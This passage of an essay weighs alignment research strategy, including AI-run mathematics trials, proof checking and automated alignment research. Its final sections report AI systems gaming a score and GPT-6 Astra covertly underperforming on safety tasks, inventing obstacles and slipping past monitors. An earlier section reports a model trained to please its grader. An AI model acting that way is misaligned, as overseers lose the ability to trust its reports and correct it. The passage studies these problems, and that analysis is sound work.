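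This supports Wentworth's warning, since a model that seeks to please its grader can pass any test that rewards good behaviour. It also supports Christiano, because the researchers detected the problem in a weaker model by trial and error. Their first design used documents that described only one party's preference, and it failed because models assumed that the other parties would agree. The researchers then set two parties against each other. They checked the new design on three models trained to please a known party. It gave the right answer in most tests, but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

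The evidence that training increased this behaviour comes from one run of one family of models, and most of the tests were short. If the method finds nothing in a new model, the model may be fine, or the invented documents may have failed to plant the belief. A more capable model might also notice that researchers had planted it.

It is unclear how much good news of this kind should reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Barak complains that they would dismiss any success because it came from systems too weak to matter. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions that data could refute. One response, in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, is that current systems may behave well because they know they couldn't take over, which would make their behaviour weak evidence about later systems.

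The two sides could still agree in advance on some results that would matter. A commenter on Barak's post said their expectations would change if failure rates fell to near zero across safety tests, or if humans fully understood the small 2019 model GPT-2. Astra's 0% meets the first standard, but only on a single test. Another commenter warned against aiming for zero, because researchers may mistake a falling failure rate for real progress.

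### Spreading out or following the best guess

Shimi thinks the field needs variety because each way of looking at a problem eventually yields less new evidence. For example, Einstein noticed clues that Henri Poincaré, a stronger mathematician who had worked on the same puzzles in physics, had missed. On this view, ten copies of the best alignment researcher would be less useful than ten people who think differently.

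A sympathetic reader worried that researchers who aim for variety will produce strange ideas without thinking carefully enough. Wentworth has pointed out that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant started from very different places and ended up working on nearly the same problem, which he found encouraging. Agreement is good evidence for a conclusion if people reached it independently, but weaker evidence if they have read and discussed one another's work for years, as many alignment researchers have.

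Whether the field should concentrate on its most promising approach or spread out depends on how likely the alternatives are to succeed. Suppose that ten researchers working on the most promising approach would have a 25% chance of success, while one working on it alone would have a 10% chance. The other nine could each try something different. If each alternative has an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one success is 32%, so spreading out is better. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 18%, so all ten should work on the most promising approach.

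A researcher doesn't have to solve this problem alone. People with different backgrounds will often have different best guesses, and a funder can support several of them. If everyone has the same best guess, the funder can pay someone to test the assumption behind it.

### Whether short-term results show when to pivot

*Playing in the dark*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who want AI to go well can't learn from short-term results when to pivot or what to pivot to. It compares their position to poker, where a strong professional's advantage over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck matters more than skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. But humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once. The post also cites the Vietnam War, which the United States lost even though the casualty and flight numbers its officials tracked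 had improved.

The argument is strongest for large goals. Nobody can tell from this year's test scores whether humanity is closer to a good outcome. But researchers usually ask smaller questions, such as whether a method does what its inventors expected. For example, Google DeepMind's team learned something useful when a simple probe beat its sparse autoencoders, even though the result didn't show whether the world had become safer.

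Failures can also be much stronger evidence than successes. If a method should work on a simple model but fails for a reason the researchers understand, they have good grounds to change or drop it. If it succeeds, it may still not work on a more capable model. Short-term results can therefore help researchers decide whether to leave an approach, but they are less useful for choosing the next one.

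*Playing in the dark* recommends a portfolio of varied bets, including some that sound wrong, and praises venture funds for committing money for ten years without reacting to noisy early results. Investors commit money to a fund for about that long, but the fund normally pays each company in stages and often refuses more money to those that disappoint. The post also claims that unpopular ideas are systematically undervalued if outcomes are surprising. That doesn't follow, because people can also overestimate unpopular ideas, so uncertainty is a reason to spread money across ideas but not to favour unpopular ones.

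### How a deadline changes the choice

Many alignment researchers think they have only a few years to solve the problem. Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the deadline, because weaker ones will eventually be able to build dangerous systems. Soares left MIRI's unpublished programme partly for lack of time. In Wu's model, impatience can lengthen or shorten the time spent on an approach, but a deadline can also make a good approach worthless.

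Suppose a research group can choose between a slow plan and a series of quick ones. The slow plan takes ten years and has a 60% chance of working. Each quick plan takes two years, so the group could try five in the same time, and each has a 12% chance of working. There is a fixed chance each year that a dangerous AI system will arrive, and a plan helps only if it succeeds before one arrives.

| Chance each year that a dangerous system arrives | Chance of having ten years | Slow plan succeeds in time | At least one quick plan succeeds in time |
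|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 42% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 21% | 28% |
| 20% | 11% | 6% | 17% |

The slow plan is better if the group has plenty of time, and the quick plans are better if the yearly risk is above about 5%.

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive may therefore choose different strategies even if they agree about every research idea. Political action can also change which research strategy is best. If an international agreement cut the yearly risk from 10% to 2%, the group should switch from the quick plans to the slow one.

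The quick plans lose much of their advantage if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them can work, and that each otherwise has a 24% chance of working. Each still has a 12% chance overall, but the slow plan is now better until the yearly risk passes about 8%.

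## Success rates when AI systems run the trials

The quick plans in the last example took two years each, but an AI system can now make a serious attempt at an open mathematics problem within hours. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI models up to $300 and 72 hours per problem. If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, the same money would pay for 500 such attempts. Few people would spend a year on a single attempt with a 1% chance of success, but 500 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

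When attempts take few resources, it also makes sense to pivot earlier, as Wu's model predicts for new approaches that take little to start. Success rates are also easier to measure, because a computer can log every failure. But somebody still has to check which results are right, and that can take far longer than producing them.

### How an automated search works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model, an evolutionary search and an automatic test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve suits problems whose answer is an object whose quality can be measured, such as an arrangement of points. It is not a general tool for proving theorems.

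A small puzzle of this kind is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to 100 as possible so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. There are about 10^30 possible sets, too many to try, but a computer can check any one of them instantly. A search might begin like this:

1. Propose: the language model writes a short program that starts at 1 and keeps doubling, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.
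2. Test: a separate program confirms that no distance repeats and awards a score of 7. It rejects another candidate that contains 1, 2 and 3, because 1 is as far from 2 as 2 is from 3.
3. Keep: the system stores the doubling program with its score.
4. Vary: the language model reads the stored program and writes a new version, which always adds the smallest number that repeats no distance. This gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, 31, 45, 66, 81 and 97, for a score of 11.

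No other number up to 100 fits into that set. To reach 12, the highest possible score, the search has to change some of the earlier numbers, which may lower the score at first. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a variety of candidates as well as the best one. Unlike successive halving, which can only eliminate candidates, this search also makes new ones from the survivors.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported testing AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on 20%. In a later study of 67 problems, it matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several. These rates are high for open problems, but an improvement usually meant a slightly better number rather than a final answer. AI systems went further in 2026, when they began to prove and disprove general statements in large numbers.

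### One week on 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of the problems on the site went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month, though people had solved some of them years earlier.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language and checked them, and human mathematicians then examined the ones it had accepted. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at every stage.

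| Stage | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Apparently solved, according to Aletheia | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Fifty of the 63 correct solutions answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Three of the five new results settled only part of a problem, and Feng and colleagues thought none of the five deserved its own research paper. They had once counted nine new results, but the number fell as they searched older publications, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) now gives four.

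The true number of correct solutions may be higher, because nobody examined the 488 answers that Aletheia rejected. But a single run's success rate ranges from under 1% to 30%, depending on the definition of success.

In January 2026, number 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone. But the problem's wording on the website was vague, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), and people first had to work out what Erdős had meant.

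### What repeated attempts add

Harder problems are a better test of how AI systems do when success is unlikely. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures, which are statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Each would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person settled it. The AI models had to write their answers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

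GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, or 3%, with one attempt at each. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000, at $300 per attempt.

They then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. The table includes the first attempts at the conjectures shown.

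| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Number 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Number 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Number 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Number 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

The attempts were far from independent. If each attempt had been equally likely to succeed on every conjecture, the 14 successes would have been spread across about 13 conjectures instead of five. Astra solved two conjectures every time and failed on most of the others every time. A shared cause of failure would produce this pattern, and every attempt relied on the same model and the same training.

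Repetition helped with the conjectures in between. Someone who had tried number 548 or 571 only once would probably have failed and might have concluded that the model couldn't solve it. Astra's cheaper disproof of number 1, which dates from 1931, cost $405. But all the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the first round, so the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each.

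### Ordinary conjectures and a much larger run

Most conjectures are less famous than the ones Bloom chose. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unsolved ones to the stronger Sol Pro, and those still unsolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

| Round | Conjectures attempted | Proposed solutions | Rate | Typical cost per attempt |
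|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | 41% | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | 22% | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | 18% | $1.71 |

The rate fell even though the models had improved and could read the earlier attempts, presumably because the first round had removed the easiest conjectures. In all, the models proposed solutions to 125 of the 200. About 105 passed a review by another copy of the same model, but no experts checked them. Some of the counterexamples were so simple, such as a graph with a single point, that Jenne and colleagues suspected the original authors had forgotten to exclude such cases.

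A formal proof agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran earlier in 2026 did less well. It settled 9 of 353 statements based on Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that the conjectures were meant to be manageable, and that a language model picked ones that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof.

OpenAI has attempted far more problems than any of these groups. On 6 October 2026 it released solutions to at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 long-standing problems it had given to an unreleased model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The success rate was about 9%. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most attempts used a single prompt and that the solved problems included 90 of the top 500 in one ranking. OpenAI solved more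 problems than Google had ten months earlier, and more important ones.

The average solution used computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total was about 32 hours per solution.

OpenAI did not publish the list of problems that its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell which kinds were hardest. Its August announcement of ten results had omitted even the number of failures, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The community wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems doesn't list every attempt either, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not."

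### The hundred most-discussed problems

One way to account for missing failures is to start with a list of problems instead of a list of attempts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in one year.

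A forecaster using that record year as a base rate would have expected two of the 100 problems to be solved in six months. Using the 1992–2025 average, which was less than one a year, they would have expected none or one. The most famous problem solved was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude models in November.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI systems had succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples to conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

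The list includes the 68 problems that remain unsolved, so the 32% rate doesn't depend on whether anyone reported failures. However, it is a rate per problem, and several companies may have tried each problem many times. Mentions also measure fame better than difficulty. Famous problems attract the most computing power, so the rate for obscure ones could be higher or lower.

Base rates from before 2026 measured how often people succeeded with the methods and time they had. Those limits, which AI systems have since partly removed, caused many of the failures that made century-old math problems look nearly impossible. Estimates of the chance of solving an open conjecture now should therefore use only attempts made with similar AI tools, even though that leaves just a few months of data.

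The new success rate may fall, because the remaining problems are probably harder on average, as the later rounds in Jenne and colleagues' study suggest. It could also rise again with the next model. It does not apply to fields where tests are slow. An AI system can propose a drug in an afternoon, but a Phase III trial still takes years to show whether the drug works.

### Why cheap checking matters

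Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 proofs and 1% of them are right. A checker passes all the right ones and some of the wrong ones.

| Share of wrong proofs that pass | Total that pass | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 110 | 91% |
| 1% | 199 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 9% |

A checker that is wrong only one time in ten makes the results almost useless unless experts read all 1,090 proofs. More attempts lengthen the list without improving the last column. Website testing has the same problem with false wins, but AI systems make it worse by producing so many weak candidates.

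Lean comes very close to the first row. For FrontierMath Erdős, a program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, uses no extra assumptions and passes a fresh check by Lean's core software. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean code, and outsiders ran the check on their own computers in hours (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*). A day after the proof's release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it.

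Human checking is much slower. In the second round of First Proof, a set of tests built from mathematicians' unpublished results, thirty expert referees graded 39 AI submissions on ten problems. They also judged originality and citation accuracy, which Lean can't do, but organisers must repeat this work for every new AI system. AI submissions passed on at least seven of the ten problems. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI's model solved about five of ten problems and Aletheia solved six.

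Only 127 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with machine-checkable code. OpenAI later withdrew three of the 722 papers, all from a group without Lean proofs.

A weak checker does even more damage inside an automated search, because the search keeps whatever scores well and later rounds build on candidates that exploit the checker's flaws. HorizonMath, another set of open problems, accepts some formulas if they match a known value to many decimal places. A model could pass by writing down the digits, so the organisers also need a language model to reject such answers.

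Even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show that the proof answers the right question. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 75 exactly as Erdős had written it, but experts then found that his wording was faulty. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Google's team spent longer searching the literature and checking what the questions meant than checking the mathematics.

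### Protein designs in the laboratory

Checking a new molecule takes more than software, but testing whether a protein binds to a chosen target is far quicker than testing a drug on patients. In November 2026 OpenAI reported such binding tests in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs bound.

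If each design has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory would need 20 independent designs for a 90% chance that at least one binds. It might need more for a difficult target, because the designs could all fail for the same reason.

Binding is only an early success, because a binding test can't show whether blocking the target helps patients. Even if every protein that bound its target entered human trials and succeeded as often as the average drug does, about 0.7% of the original designs would win approval.

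### Automated alignment research

Alignment researchers would benefit greatly from quick, inexpensive trials if they have as little time as many of them think. But few answers in their field can be checked as reliably as Lean checks proofs, so most experiments with automated research have used narrow questions with a numerical score.

*Automated Alignment Researchers*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on answers from a weaker one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the same problem in 2023. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong model it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. After five more days, the AI researchers had closed 97%, with about 800 hours of combined work and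 at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method did worse under new conditions. It closed 47% of the gap on coding tasks and produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Some of the AI systems running the trials also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the weak model. People caught this, but a search with thousands of trials could produce more tricks than they have time to find.

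An AI system doing research may also put less effort into some projects than others. In September 2026 Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that GPT-6 Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI had written that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

In November OpenAI confirmed part of this concern in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share in both.

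The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Instead, Astra did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

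Hidden underperformance makes a failed trial much harder to interpret. Suppose an alignment idea has a 50% chance of being valid, and an AI researcher doing its best would get a valid idea to work 80% of the time. One failure then lowers the chance that the idea is valid to 17%. If the AI researcher underperforms by the same proportion as Astra, it gets a valid idea to work only 50% of the time, and the chance that the idea is valid after one failure is actually 33%. Someone who doesn't know about the underperformance will drop good ideas too soon.

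A laboratory could repeat a sample of the failed trials with a different model or with people. Running the same model again wouldn't solve the problem, because each copy may hold back for the same reason. The laboratory could also add ideas it already knows work to the trials, as LIGO's team did when it planted a fake signal, and count how often the AI researcher reports that they fail.
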